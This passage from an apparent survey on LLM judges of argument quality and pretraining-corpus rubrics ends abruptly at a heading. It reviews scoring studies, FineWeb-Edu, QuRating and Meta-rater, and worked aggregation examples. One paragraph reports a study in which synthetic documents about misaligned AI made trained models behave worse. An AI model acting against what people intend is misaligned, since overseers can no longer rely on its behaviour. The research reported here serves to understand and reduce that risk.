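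Only the ratio between two strengths has any meaning, and each pair in this dataset is drawn from a single topic, so a strength of 6 on one topic isn't comparable with a 6 on another. Ranking a whole crawl would require comparing pages on different subjects, and it is hard to say whether a page about vaccines is more reasonable than a page about rent control.

Each model judged every pair three times, and the researchers used the majority answer. They fitted one set of argument strengths to each model's answers and another to the crowd workers' answers, then correlated the two. They tried three prompts. The shortest asked only which argument was "logically", "rhetorically" or "dialectically" stronger. Another added three example pairs with human answers, and a third added the taxonomy's definitions of the sub-dimensions. The table gives the Pearson correlation for six of the models, averaged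 over the three qualities.

| Model | Question only | With three examples | With the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 0.442 | 0.473 | 0.465 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.463 | 0.453 | 0.435 |
| Command-R-104B | 0.365 | 0.392 | 0.354 |
| Olmo2-32B | 0.402 | 0.296 | 0.398 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.188 |
| Mistral-22B | −0.086 | −0.047 | −0.072 |

Llama-70B with examples did best, at 0.473. The examples came from human judgements on the same topic, which a corpus builder wouldn't have for most pages, so the best result without examples, 0.463 for Qwen2.5-72B, is a more realistic guide.

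The right-hand column shows that adding the taxonomy's definitions lowered the correlation for nine of the 12 models, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to borrow their wording. The prompt may partly explain the drop. It told the models to think step by step but accepted only "A", "B" or "Tie" as an answer, so they could not work through the criteria in writing. None of the prompts stated the topic either, although two of the three dialectical criteria depend on it.

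### Why the kappa of 0.493 misleads

Llama-70B gave the same answer as the crowd worker for 52.93% of pairs, and the study reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.493, which it describes as moderate. This can't be the usual kappa, because random answers score 0.29 in the same table and always answering "A" scores about 0.43, when both should score about zero.

The published counts of answers are enough to recalculate it. For logical quality, people chose A, B and a tie in 44.6%, 41.0% and 14.4% of pairs, and Llama-70B did so in 64.7%, 31.4% and 3.8%. By chance alone they would agree on about 42% of pairs. They actually agreed on 53%, so:

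κ = (0.53 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.19

The values for the other two qualities are also about 0.19 or 0.20. By the study's count, always answering "A" would match the crowd worker on 46.87% of pairs, only six points below the best model.

A fair benchmark for the model would be how well people agree with each other, but that is unknown here because each pair had only one rater. The closest figure is the kappa of 0.42 that Toledo and colleagues found between people comparing IBM's arguments. Agreement on the pairs in this study would probably be lower, because IBM's pairs were easier to judge and their raters couldn't declare a tie. Even so, 0.19 leaves a lot of room for improvement, at least for these models, which already had newer versions when the study appeared.

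The correlation of 0.473 also has a ceiling below 1, because each human strength score is based on only about 22 individual judgements. No one has estimated that ceiling, and doing so would require a second set of raters.

The researchers' figures suggest that combining several large models would improve little on Llama-70B alone, because the models' judgments overlap so much. The researchers propose that a combination might do better, since different models may detect different things. But Qwen2.5-72B's argument strengths correlate with Llama-70B's at 0.83, much more closely than either model's correlate with people's. Averaging the two models' strengths would raise the correlation with human strengths only to about 0.49.

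### Whole speeches

These texts are all short. The best test on longer ones is by Sternlicht and colleagues, who had language models rate debate speeches. To measure a model's agreement with individual raters, they took pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches and replaced one person in each pair with the model. They also compared each model's ranking with the average of all 15 human ratings.

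The two measures can favour different judges. Llama-3.1-8B matched individual people better than the 70-billion-parameter version did, but the larger model ranked the speeches better, probably because only kappa penalises a judge for using the scale differently from people. Ranking matters more for keeping the best tenth of a crawl, while use of the scale matters more for keeping every page that scores at least 4.

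Newer and more elaborate methods didn't reliably help. OpenAI's o3, a model designed to reason at length before answering, did worse than several ordinary models. Asking the models for a sentence or two of justification slightly improved most of the larger ones and made some of the smaller ones worse. Combining three weak judges helped a little, but combining the strong ones had no effect.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches on the same topics. The best judge from each of five model families rated them higher than the speeches by expert human debaters. Some of the judges came from companies other than OpenAI, so a preference for their own writing can't fully explain the higher ratings. Length probably doesn't explain them either, since GPT-4.1's speeches had at most 600 words and the original set averaged 614.

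GPT-4.1's speeches may have scored higher because they were better argued, but Sternlicht and colleagues think their tidy structure may have raised the scores. Each was divided into an opening, three arguments and a summary, while the human speeches were transcripts of recordings. The researchers had no human ratings of the new speeches to check against. When scoring a web crawl, a judge that prefers tidy structure would mark down transcripts of hearings and interviews, however good their reasoning, and favour pages written by language models.

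Speeches are also easier to judge than web pages in some respects. Each speech came with its topic and was known to be an attempt to persuade an audience. The researchers limited the judges to 4,096 tokens, which is enough for a speech and the instructions but too few for a long article with comments.

### What else moves a score

The order of the two arguments in a pair strongly affected some of the judges in the 2026 study. People chose the first and second argument about equally often, but with the shortest prompt, Mistral-22B chose the second in about 90% of pairs and Command-R-104B chose the first in 72% to 80%. Mistral-22B's correlation was almost zero because an argument's estimated strength mostly reflected how often it happened to come second. Order still affected the choices when the prompt included examples. Mistral-7B then chose the second argument in 95% of pairs for logical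 quality and the first in 85% for rhetorical quality.

Running a prompt again doesn't reveal this kind of bias. The study describes its models as stable because the three runs gave three different answers for at most 7.75% of pairs. But that figure leaves out pairs on which only two runs agreed. In the worst case, Mistral-22B with examples, all three runs agreed on only 35% of pairs. Several other models gave the same answer in every run for each of the 13,952 pairs, which is odd at a temperature of 1. The runs may have shared a random seed, in which case they were not independent.

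Scoring one text at a time avoids the problem of order, but a model may still fail to return a score. PaLM 2 gave no score in about 23% of cases, mostly because content policies blocked posts on subjects such as pornography or posts with offensive statements. GPT-3.5 failed to answer in about 1% of cases. If a judge does not score pages about certain subjects and the corpus builder discards unscored pages, the corpus will lose those subjects regardless of the quality of the arguments.

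Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh tested whether a speaker's gender affects the scores. They told each model that the argument came from a female or male company representative, added a prejudiced sentence and changed the system instructions. Scores moved by an average of 0.03 to 0.22 points, on scales of at most two points. GPT-4o's scores moved most, but by similar amounts for women and men, so its shifts may be a reaction to the altered prompt rather than to gender. The evidence of a gender effect is clearer for Gemma 2, whose persuasiveness scores moved by 0.19 points for men, mostly upwards, and 0.09 for women. An ordinary web page wouldn't include a prejudiced instruction, but it often has an author's name, which a builder could remove before scoring.

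None of these four studies reports how closely a judge's scores correlate with text length. This is a serious omission for the 2017 posts, because the experts tended to score longer posts higher, so a judge that scored posts by length alone would agree with the experts to some extent.

The studies also don't test whether an argument's political or moral stance affects the judge's score, although the 2017 posts would make this easy because they are evenly split between the two sides of each issue. A judge that scored one side well above the experts' average and the other side well below it would probably be grading the opinion rather than the quality of the argument.

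### One impression or several

Llama-70B's scores correlated almost equally well with people's scores for logical (0.474), rhetorical (0.476) and dialectical quality (0.469). The researchers take this as a sign that the three are equally hard to judge. The correlations could also be this close because the model and the crowd workers each formed roughly one general impression of each argument.

Comparing the model's logical ranking with people's rhetorical ranking could separate these explanations. If the two matched as well as the model's and people's logical rankings did, the separate labels would add no information. The study doesn't report this comparison. It acknowledges that a model asked about logic might favor confident phrasing, and that no prompt told the models to ignore the other qualities. In the financial study, a single prompt asked for all four scores, which makes it even easier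 for one score to influence the next.

Sternlicht and colleagues collected only one score per speech, but they also examined the reasons Llama-3.3-70B gave for its scores. Its most common remarks included ones about the coherence of the whole speech and the strength of its arguments, while remarks about evidence and undeveloped points were less common. The model therefore has the vocabulary to distinguish these qualities. However, the reasons may not have determined the scores, since a model can write a plausible justification for almost any number.

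### When the raters are right to disagree

The methods described so far treat human scores as the target. Romberg and colleagues object to this because they consider much of the disagreement between raters legitimate. They call for perspectivism, which trains models to represent these differences. Averaging scores can hide a valid minority view. Views also change, and a model that represents several of them should work better when a minority view becomes the majority view.

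For example, the average effectiveness score for the ironic post about censorship in GAQCorpus doesn't match how any rater read it. Only 24 of the 103 datasets that Romberg and colleagues reviewed include individual ratings, so most don't let readers examine the ratings behind such averages. In three datasets, the researchers excluded people whose ratings were inconsistent with other raters', which raises agreement partly by removing evidence of disagreement.

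The objection applies even more strongly to an LLM judge. Scores from a group of human raters show where the raters disagreed, and researchers can study that disagreement later. A single model run at a low temperature gives nearly the same answer every time, so its scores don't show which texts are contested.

A program might be able to predict where people will disagree. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) studied which human values people see behind an argument. One argument for a multi-party political system was that it would bring in new ideas. One annotator linked this to universalism, and another to achievement and personal security. The study used eight common values and four annotators who had rated many of the same arguments, and it counted a case as subjective if at least one of the four differed from the rest.

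The researchers first trained models to imitate each annotator and looked for cases where the imitations differed. This approach had F1 scores of 0.25 to 0.36, worse than the 0.51 from random guessing. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that are found. Models trained to predict disagreement directly did much better, and the best of them, based on Llama-3.1-8B, reached 0.80. However, the direct models had an advantage because the researchers could balance their data with paraphrases of the rarer kind of case. The annotators disagreed about values rather than quality, so the method would need a new test before anyone used it to flag pages whose cogency is in dispute.

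Any rule for keeping or dropping pages needs a single number for each page, but that number doesn't have to be an average. Suppose four raters give one page 1, 1, 5 and 5, and another page 3, 3, 3 and 3. Both average 3. A rule that keeps any page rated 4 or higher by at least half the raters would keep the first and drop the second. A rule that drops any page with a 1 would do the opposite. Neither rule is neutral, but a corpus builder who saves the separate ratings for the labelled sample can compare the results before choosing one.

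The builder can also choose qualities on which people's backgrounds matter less. Romberg and colleagues note that researchers consider effectiveness more subjective than an argument's benefit to a discussion that seeks agreement. Sufficiency also looks safer than effectiveness, since Stab and Gurevych's raters agreed well on it in student essays.

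## Quality rubrics already applied to pretraining corpora

Corpus builders already score billions of pages with written rubrics, but these rubrics mostly measure how useful a page is for teaching or how complex its reasoning is. Some builders have also trained language models on high-scoring pages, which provides a kind of evidence that argument researchers rarely have.

### FineWeb-Edu, from prompt to corpus

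In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) set the pattern that later projects followed. They cleaned 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, which left 15 trillion tokens of English text, and then searched that text for educational content.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 460,000 pages for their usefulness in school teaching. Its prompt sets out a scale from 0 to 5, with points added one at a time. A page earns the first point for "some basic information relevant to educational topics", even if it also carries advertisements. It earns the second for touching on school subjects, perhaps superficially or in a disorganised way, and the third for introducing key concepts from the curriculum. Only a page with outstanding educational value earns all five. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* still uses this prompt in its 2026 experiments,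 adding only information about the language.

Penedo and colleagues tried several prompt formats and found that having the model add up points worked better than having it choose one score from a list of described levels. They also told the model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

For the small classifier, they took an existing embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and trained a linear regression to predict Llama's score from those numbers. They trained on 410,000 of the labelled pages and tested on another 50,000. With a cut-off of 3, the classifier reached an F1 of 82%, which measures agreement with Llama, not with people.

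Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100 chips. The builders kept pages that scored at least 3 after rounding, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the text. They chose this cut-off because it gave the best balance between performance on knowledge tests and performance on other tests, such as picking a plausible ending for a passage.

Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either unfiltered FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. With the filter, accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

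### What a school rubric does to arguments

Of the dimensions in the 2017 taxonomy, the FineWeb-Edu rubric comes closest to covering clarity and arrangement, because it mentions disorganised and incoherent writing. It does not assess whether premises are believable or support a conclusion. A page explaining photosynthesis can therefore earn full marks without arguing for anything, and a careful case for rent control earns points only for its educational content.

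Penedo and colleagues found that the filter also favours topics such as education and history and reduces business, law, entertainment and travel. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers than models trained on unfiltered FineWeb, but worse at predicting text from Reddit and 4chan. This suggests that the filter removes much of the writing in which people argue with each other.

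It also responds to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised the classifier's scores in all 26 subject areas. People then applied the FineWeb-Edu prompt to some of the pages, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1. That is a large gap on a six-level scale, but these were the pages whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. A preference for encyclopaedic prose is a particular problem for argumentative pages because encyclopaedias avoid taking sides.

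### QuRating's comparisons

*QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of pages on four qualities: writing style, required expertise, facts and trivia, and educational value. Educational value is the closest to argument quality, and its prompt gives as examples "clear explanations, step-by-step reasoning, or questions and answers". Step-by-step reasoning is somewhat related to local sufficiency, but the prompt doesn't require the steps to be correct or give credit for answering an objection. The writing style question, which favours "polished and beautiful" prose, overlaps with clarity and appropriateness.

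The researchers looked for qualities that apply to a wide variety of text and produce few ties. Cogency would fail both requirements on a web crawl because it doesn't apply to pages without arguments, and any two such pages would tie. Educational value meets both because almost any two pages can differ in how much a reader could learn from them.

To test GPT-3.5 as a judge, the researchers collected 40 clearly better and 40 clearly worse documents for each quality, giving 1,600 pairs per quality. GPT-3.5 agreed with their choices on more than 97% of the pairs for every quality except facts and trivia, where it agreed on 92%. This is by far the highest agreement for any scheme so far, but the researchers deliberately chose easy pairs, and they had also written the prompts.

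In a smaller test with finer differences between documents, the researchers ranked ten documents by writing style and compared their ranking with GPT-3.5's. When GPT-3.5 compared documents in pairs, the Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.79, meaning they agreed on the order of about 90% of the pairs. When it scored each document from 1 to 10, the correlation was 0.61, or agreement on about 80% of the pairs.

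To score the whole corpus, the researchers had GPT-3.5 judge 250,000 pairs of pages for each quality, showing it each pair in both orders to offset order bias. They then used the Bradley-Terry model to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model to score single pages in line with those judgments.

QuRating also differs from FineWeb-Edu in how it uses the scores. Instead of keeping everything above a cut-off, it draws pages at random with better odds for higher scores:

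chance of drawing a page ∝ exp(s / τ)

Here s is the page's score, and τ sets how much the score matters. A page that scores two points above another is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn when τ = 2, and about 55 times as likely when τ = 0.5. Wettig and colleagues found that keeping only the top pages produced models that did very well on some tasks and poorly on others, while sampling with τ = 2 gave more even results. Sampling by educational value improved performance on every task, by 1.8% on average, roughly what 50% more training would have achieved. Sampling by writing style made the models better at predicting text but hardly improved task performance.

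A corpus builder scoring arguments might use the same sampling method. With scores as noisy as those for cogency, a strict cut-off would discard many pages because of rating errors, while sampling would keep some of them.

### Meta-rater's score for reasoning

*Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) came closer to scoring argument quality by rating pages from 0 to 5 for reasoning. It also scored professionalism, readability and cleanliness. Points on the reasoning scale add up, as in FineWeb-Edu. A page can earn the first point for "presenting a viewpoint without supporting evidence or detailed explanations". The second point is for simple arguments or examples. The third requires several connected arguments and might involve "comparing various viewpoints", and the fourth might involve "assessing the pros and cons of different solutions". The fifth requires something like a complex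 mathematical model or high-level strategic thinking.

The lower steps resemble local sufficiency, because a page with reasons scores above one with a bare opinion. The comparison of viewpoints is close to global sufficiency, though a page can compare views without rebutting any of them. The scale doesn't assess local acceptability, so a conspiracy theory with many connected steps could score a 4. The one-sentence argument against the death penalty, which Wachsmuth and colleagues consider logically sound, would get a 2 at best because the scale measures how complex the reasoning is.

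Professionalism has no close counterpart in the taxonomy. It measures the "degree of expertise and prerequisite knowledge" a reader needs, and may conflict with clarity.

The researchers never compared the scores with human ratings. They chose Llama-3.3-70B to label the pages because its scores on 1,000 documents agreed best with GPT-4's. Their small classifier for reasoning reached an F1 of about 90% against Llama's labels, but this only means that it learned to reproduce those labels. The sample pages they print give reason to doubt the labels themselves. For reasoning, an announcement of the opening shows at a concert venue in Hull received a 3, a report on a student who died while train hopping received a 4, and a review of a jazz saxophonist's first album received a 5. The printed excerpts are incomplete, but nothing in them resembles what the rubric describes.

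Zhuang and colleagues told the judge to ignore the length of the text. They compared their scores with other measures, including word count, and report only weak correlations, below 0.6, with most of them. But a correlation just below 0.6 would not be weak, and it would exceed every length baseline in GAQCorpus.

### Eighteen labels per page

*propella-1* gives each document 18 labels instead of a single score, using a rubric of about 8,000 words. Idahl and colleagues trained three small language models to apply the rubric and released labels for three billion documents. Several labels overlap with parts of the 2017 taxonomy.

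| Label | Wording from the rubric | Nearest dimension | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning indicators, top level | "draws conclusions from evidence and reasoning" | Local sufficiency | Whether the evidence is believable |
| Commercial bias | "Are alternatives/drawbacks mentioned?" | Global sufficiency | Whether the author answers the drawbacks |
| Information density | "saying the same thing in different ways" (a fault) | Local sufficiency, since circular arguments give no support | Most other weak arguments |
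| Content quality, top level | "natural flow and logical organization" | Clarity and arrangement | Support for the conclusion |
| Content type, opinion or editorial | "may cite evidence but prioritizes viewpoint" | None | All argument quality |

The content-type label could help check whether a document is argumentative. A corpus builder could select opinion pieces with the highest level of reasoning and little commercial bias, which a single score wouldn't allow. Including the "analytical" content type would add research and investigative reports that develop arguments.

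The educational value rubric places opinion pieces and reviews in the lowest two of its five levels unless they include practical instruction. Anyone who filtered by educational value first would therefore discard most editorials before assessing their reasoning.

The reasoning label also depends partly on vocabulary. Under the rubric's shortcuts, a page with at least five cues such as "because", "therefore" and "thus" per thousand tokens is rated at least "explanatory", the second-highest level. But an author can write "therefore" before a conclusion that doesn't follow. Signal words also misled Stab and Gurevych's essay classifier.

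The largest of the three models scored 0.779 for overall agreement with Gemini-3-Pro on 3,000 test documents. This score combines several statistics, so it isn't comparable with the kappas for human raters. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that both models may make the same errors, and they had not yet tested whether filtering by the labels improves a trained model. The labels show large differences between sources. Among German documents, a collection of PDFs had about 12 times as much analytical reasoning as an ordinary web crawl.

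*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) likewise organises 24 trillion tokens of web text with a taxonomy, using a model with about half a billion parameters that was trained to apply it. Its training experiments cover mathematics, code, medicine and science. Success in these fields would be weak evidence of success with editorials, because a proof or a medical explanation seldom has to address opposing arguments.

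None of these corpora has scores from an argument-quality scheme. *Meta-rater* and *propella-1* cite no work on argument quality, so research on pretraining data and research on argument quality seem to have developed their rubrics separately. CORTEX and CuraWeb, which give credit for argumentation and logicality, come about as close to such a scheme as the reasoning scales do.

### What the scores cost

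More detailed scoring takes more compute. FineWeb-Edu's classifier needed about 400 H100 hours per trillion tokens. QuRating's larger model took 520 hours for 260 billion tokens, or about 2,000 per trillion, but it produced four scores. The largest propella-1 model would need about 10,300 hours to assign all 18 labels to a billion pages.

Zhuang and colleagues used slightly more computation to rate their corpus with four classifiers than to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of it. They point out that others can reuse the scores and that scoring takes up a smaller share of the computation for larger models. Each of their scores took about 14 times as much computation as FineWeb-Edu's, probably in large part because their classifiers accept up to 4,096 tokens of a page, while FineWeb-Edu's accepts only 512.

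Strict filters can also discard a lot of suitable text. *LittleLearner* describes a model whose training text was meant to stay within what American children learn up to fifth grade. In tests, its filter let almost nothing harder through but rejected roughly 60% of the suitable material. That loss may be acceptable when good pages are plentiful. Well-supported arguments are scarcer, so a corpus builder who wants them may have to let more unsuitable pages through.

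### Pages that are too long to score

Zhuang and colleagues report that less than half of the documents in SlimPajama, their mostly web-based corpus, fit in a window of 512 tokens, while about 95% fit in one of 4,096. The windows cover a smaller share of the text than of the documents, because a few documents are extremely long. The average document has about 1,340 tokens, so a scorer that reads only the first 512 tokens of each covers at most 38% of the corpus. Interpolating between the published percentiles suggests about 30%. Reading the first 4,096 tokens would still cover only around three-quarters of the text.

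Some quality scoring methods truncate long documents, while others average scores across segments. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), which scores German pages for coherence, information value and educational quality, cuts each page at 4,096 tokens. QuRating divides documents into segments of up to 512 tokens and averages their scores, giving longer segments more weight. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) also averages FineWeb-Edu classifier scores over chunks.

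The choice can decide whether a page stays in the corpus. Suppose an article of 1,500 tokens has segments of 512, 512 and 476 tokens that score 2, 4 and 3. A scorer that reads only the opening gives it a 2, but the weighted average is:

(512 × 2 + 512 × 4 + 476 × 3) / 1,500 = 3.0

With a cut-off of 3, the article survives only if the scorer averages.

However, averaging segment scores doesn't solve the problem for argument, because separate segments, like the sentences that ArgumenText extracts, don't show how the author answers an objection elsewhere on the page.

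A 512-token limit would truncate even fairly short opinion pieces. At Zhuang and colleagues' ratio of 1.3 tokens per word, the *New York Times* editorials in El Baff's study had about 590 to 850 tokens, so the limit would cut off between an eighth and two-fifths of each one. The missing text might include the author's reply to critics.

Some rubrics make missing text harder to notice. Under the *propella-1* rubric, a truncation marker at the end of a document must not lower its completeness score. This is fair to the document's author, since the builder shortened the text. But a judge of global sufficiency would need the opposite instruction, to withhold a score if the missing text might answer an objection. The *propella-1* models accept up to 64,000 tokens, so such cuts would be rare.

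### Do models learn more from reasoned pages?

Zhuang and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of the rubrics. They used each score to select 30 billion tokens from the same corpus, then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection. The table shows the percentage accuracy of some of these models on multiple-choice tests.

| Selection | General knowledge | Commonsense reasoning | Reading comprehension | Average |
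|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.8 | 43.9 | 30.0 | 43.8 |
| Random, twice as much text | 56.0 | 44.9 | 31.5 | 45.7 |
| Meta-rater: professionalism | 56.1 | 44.7 | 29.9 | 45.3 |
| Meta-rater: reasoning | 55.6 | 44.9 | 30.5 | 45.3 |
| Meta-rater: cleanliness | 56.5 | 44.9 | 30.7 | 45.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 55.8 | 45.5 | 31.1 | 45.8 |
| QuRating: writing style | 57.1 | 46.3 | 28.2 | 45.8 |
| QuRating: educational value | 57.7 | 46.7 | 28.1 | 46.2 |
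| All 25 scores combined | 58.9 | 45.4 | 31.6 | 47.0 |

Selecting for reasoning clearly beat random selection, but it did no better than selecting for clean formatting. On the commonsense reasoning tests, it raised scores by less than one point, while selecting text that resembled books raised them by three. The differences between most of the rubrics are small, and the study gives only one result for each, so their exact order isn't very reliable.

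The best selection combined 25 scores. To find the weights, the researchers selected text using hundreds of random weightings, trained a tiny model on each selection and fitted a second model to predict which weighting would work best. Equal weights would have been 4% each. Reasoning received 4.4%, less than the 4.9% given to a score for the share of words that contain no letters. Writing style received only 0.05%. The researchers say this low weight fits an earlier finding that well-written text did no better than a random sample, but in their own table well-written text beats the random sample by two points.

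These results don't show that good reasoning is useless as training material. The doubtful sample pages suggest that the score may not have picked out good reasoning. None of the test tasks requires a model to build an argument or answer an objection. The models also processed at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so they would often have processed the claim and the rebuttal in a long essay separately.

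### Opinion pages and documents about AI

*Register Always Matters* (2025), from a linguistics group at the University of Turku, selected text by register instead of quality. The group trained models on different registers of web text, then on combinations of those that had done well. Including Opinion improved overall performance. Adding Interactive discussion or Spoken text while reducing Opinion, how-to guides and informational descriptions lowered performance.

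Builders who filter by educational value may therefore be removing opinion pages that would help. The result supports scoring arguments only indirectly, though, because the benefit could come from the vocabulary or subject matter of opinion pages. A fairer test would compare well-argued and badly argued opinion pages of similar length on the same topics. The poor results for Interactive discussion also matter, since much of the web's arguing happens in forum threads.

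Training documents may also influence how a model behaves, not just what it knows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI (systems that act against what people intend) made the models behave noticeably worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

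The documents in that experiment differed in what they described rather than in how well they argued, so the experiment doesn't show that training on careful arguments makes a model more careful. But it is a reason to pay more attention to the stance of the selected pages. If an argument scorer consistently favored one side of a dispute, a model trained on the pages it selected might learn some of that preference along with the reasoning. Tice and colleagues tested this kind of influence only for text about AI, and it may be weaker on subjects where the training data includes millions of pages from both sides.

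## Scoring a whole document dimension by dimension

The corpus rubrics give little or no credit for answering an objection, so a builder who wants to score that has to use the 2017 taxonomy. Wachsmuth and colleagues wrote its definitions "for an author who argues about an issue to a target audience". A crawled page may have no such author, issue or audience, and many pages also lack a conclusion for the reasons to support.

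### What each dimension needs besides the text

The conclusion is the easiest to recover, because a careful reader of an argumentative page can usually state it even if the author didn't. The issue is harder, since a page rarely mentions the wider dispute it belongs to. The reader mostly has to guess the audience, and may be unable to identify the author. *Quality Assessment of Web-Based Information Related to Diet During Pregnancy* (Suzuki, Nishimura and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 20 Japanese pages that Google returned on that subject, and half gave no author or username.

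Wachsmuth and Werner expected some dimensions, such as arrangement, to show in an argument's wording, while relevance depends on context and acceptability on knowledge of the topic. The table applies this reasoning to all eleven sub-dimensions.

| Sub-dimension | What the judge needs besides the text | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local acceptability | Knowledge of the subject, an audience | Usable if reworded | Raters accepted premises that merely sounded believable. A better question is what support the page gives for them. |
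| Local relevance | A conclusion | Usable if reworded | Premises can't be sufficient without being relevant, so a full separate score adds little. A judge could just note reasons that have no bearing on the conclusion. |
| Local sufficiency | A conclusion | Usable as it stands | The premises are on the page, and trained raters agreed well about student essays. |
| Credibility | An author | Not usable | Many pages name nobody, and a confident tone can earn trust that the content doesn't deserve. |
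| Emotional appeal | An audience | Not usable | It measures how receptive readers become, and the 2017 experts agreed on it least. |
| Clarity | An issue, to judge whether the text stays on it | Usable if reworded | A judge can check whether readers can tell what the page claims, but needs an instruction to ignore spelling and polish. |
| Appropriateness | An audience and a setting | Usable if reworded | The experts seldom all agreed on it. Insults and threats are easier to identify. |
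| Arrangement | Nothing, if the page is complete | Usable as it stands | The order is visible, and it matters more in 1,500 words than in one sentence. |
| Global acceptability | An audience | Not usable | It depends on what unknown readers would tolerate. A check for insults covers the visible part. |
| Global relevance | An issue from outside the page | Not usable | Almost any page is relevant to an issue that the judge derived from it. |
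| Global sufficiency | An issue and its foreseeable objections | Usable if reworded | Top scores were almost absent in 2017. Separate questions about mentioning, describing and answering objections would be easier to judge. |

"Usable as it stands" means that the definition fits a whole page. It doesn't guarantee that raters will agree.

Credibility is the hardest dimension to decide on. A judge could apply the 2017 definition to an anonymous page, but the 2017 scores were hard to predict from the text alone, and a question about sources would cover much of what a reader wants to know.

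### One page, five arguments

Local sufficiency applies to one argument at a time, so a page with several arguments needs a rule for combining their scores. Suppose a page gives five arguments for closing Mill Lane to cars. A judge scores the cogency of each argument from 1 to 5 and weights each argument by its importance to the case.

| Argument for closing the street | Cogency | Weight |
|---|---|---|
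| Police records show 23 injuries in six years, nearly all involving cars, and drivers have another route | 4 | 0.4 |
| A monitor outside the school often records illegal levels of exhaust fumes, which fall on market days when the street is closed | 4 | 0.3 |
| Shop takings rose in a nearby town after it closed a similar street | 3 | 0.1 |
| Two residents say the noise keeps them awake | 2 | 0.1 |
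| Anyone who has visited Amsterdam knows that people are happier without cars | 1 | 0.1 |

The mean is 14 / 5 = 2.8, and the minimum is 1. The weighted average is:

0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.4

With a cut-off of 3, the page stays in the corpus under the weighted average and drops out under the other two rules.

The mean is simple, and averaging cancels some of the judge's random errors. It also discourages padding a case with weak reasons. But a weak remark lowers the mean even if readers can easily ignore it. If the author deleted the sentence about Amsterdam, the mean would rise to 3.25 and the page would pass, although the case for closing the street would be no stronger. The mean also depends on how the judge counts arguments. A judge who treated injuries to cyclists and to pedestrians as separate arguments, each scoring 4, would get a mean of 18 / 6 = 3.0, and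 the same text would pass.

The minimum makes sense when one bad part can ruin the whole. *Weakly Supervised Fine-grained Span-Level Framework for Chinese Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (2025) scores the revised passages in junior doctors' reports and combines the scores by average or minimum. Under the minimum, one unqualified passage fails the report, which seems reasonable when an error could affect a patient's treatment. The minimum also suits an argument in which each step depends on the one before. But the arguments about Mill Lane are independent, so the injury figures still support closing the street even if the remark about Amsterdam is silly.

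Taking the minimum score also penalises long pages. Suppose every argument on a page deserves a 4, but the judge's scores vary around 4 with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the errors follow a bell curve, the lowest of five scores will average about 3.1, and the lowest of twelve about 2.7. With a cut-off of 3, the longer page would usually fail because the judge had more chances to make a mistake.

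A weighted average comes closest to how a sensible reader would treat the page, but the result depends on the weights someone chooses. If the Amsterdam remark had a weight of 0.4 and the injuries had 0.1, the average would be 2.5 and the page would fail. A judge who sets the weights after scoring might also favor the arguments that scored well, so the judge should list and weight the arguments before scoring them. With that precaution, the weighted average is the best of the three rules for independent arguments, while the minimum is better for a chain of reasoning.

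It is unclear whether any of these rules would match people's judgement of a whole page, because the evidence from essays on how parts relate to the whole is indirect. Existing benchmarks may not help much either. Ajjour and colleagues limit each input in ArgBench to 1,024 tokens, while the Mill Lane page has about 1,950, at 1.3 tokens per word.

### Adding up the dimensions

Combining different qualities into one score can also give some more weight than others. *ExecRubrics* (2026) includes a scoring program that GPT-5.5 wrote for the taxonomy. The program has a separate function for each of the 14 dimensions other than overall quality, and it adds up the results. The sum includes the three main qualities as well as their parts, so six of its 14 terms are rhetorical, four are logical and four are dialectical. If the functions use similar scales, persuasiveness counts for more than logic,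 perhaps unintentionally.

The code also relies on surface features. Its word lists include "because", "therefore", "evidence" and "study", so an author could probably raise a score by mentioning evidence without giving any. The cogency function labels some texts "too short to establish strong cogency", which would build in the length bias that already affects human scores.

A sum can also hide a serious weakness. QUEST, a checklist for online health articles, gives weighted points, out of 28, for naming the author, citing sources, avoiding conflicts of interest and similar features. Suzuki and colleagues used it on the pregnancy pages. A municipal page that cited no sources scored 14, one point below the highest total in the study. The only page that referred to an identifiable study scored 12. It lost points for promoting a particular treatment or product, so the order may be fair, but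 readers can't tell from the totals alone that the higher-scoring page cited nothing.

Scores with the same name may not be comparable across kinds of text. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a study of automatic essay scoring, does not average traits across essay types because this would "conflate distinct constructs under a shared label". Web pages differ far more than school essays do, and good arrangement in a tutorial differs from good arrangement in an editorial. A builder should store the separate scores and compare pages of the same type before producing any total.

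### Six hard documents

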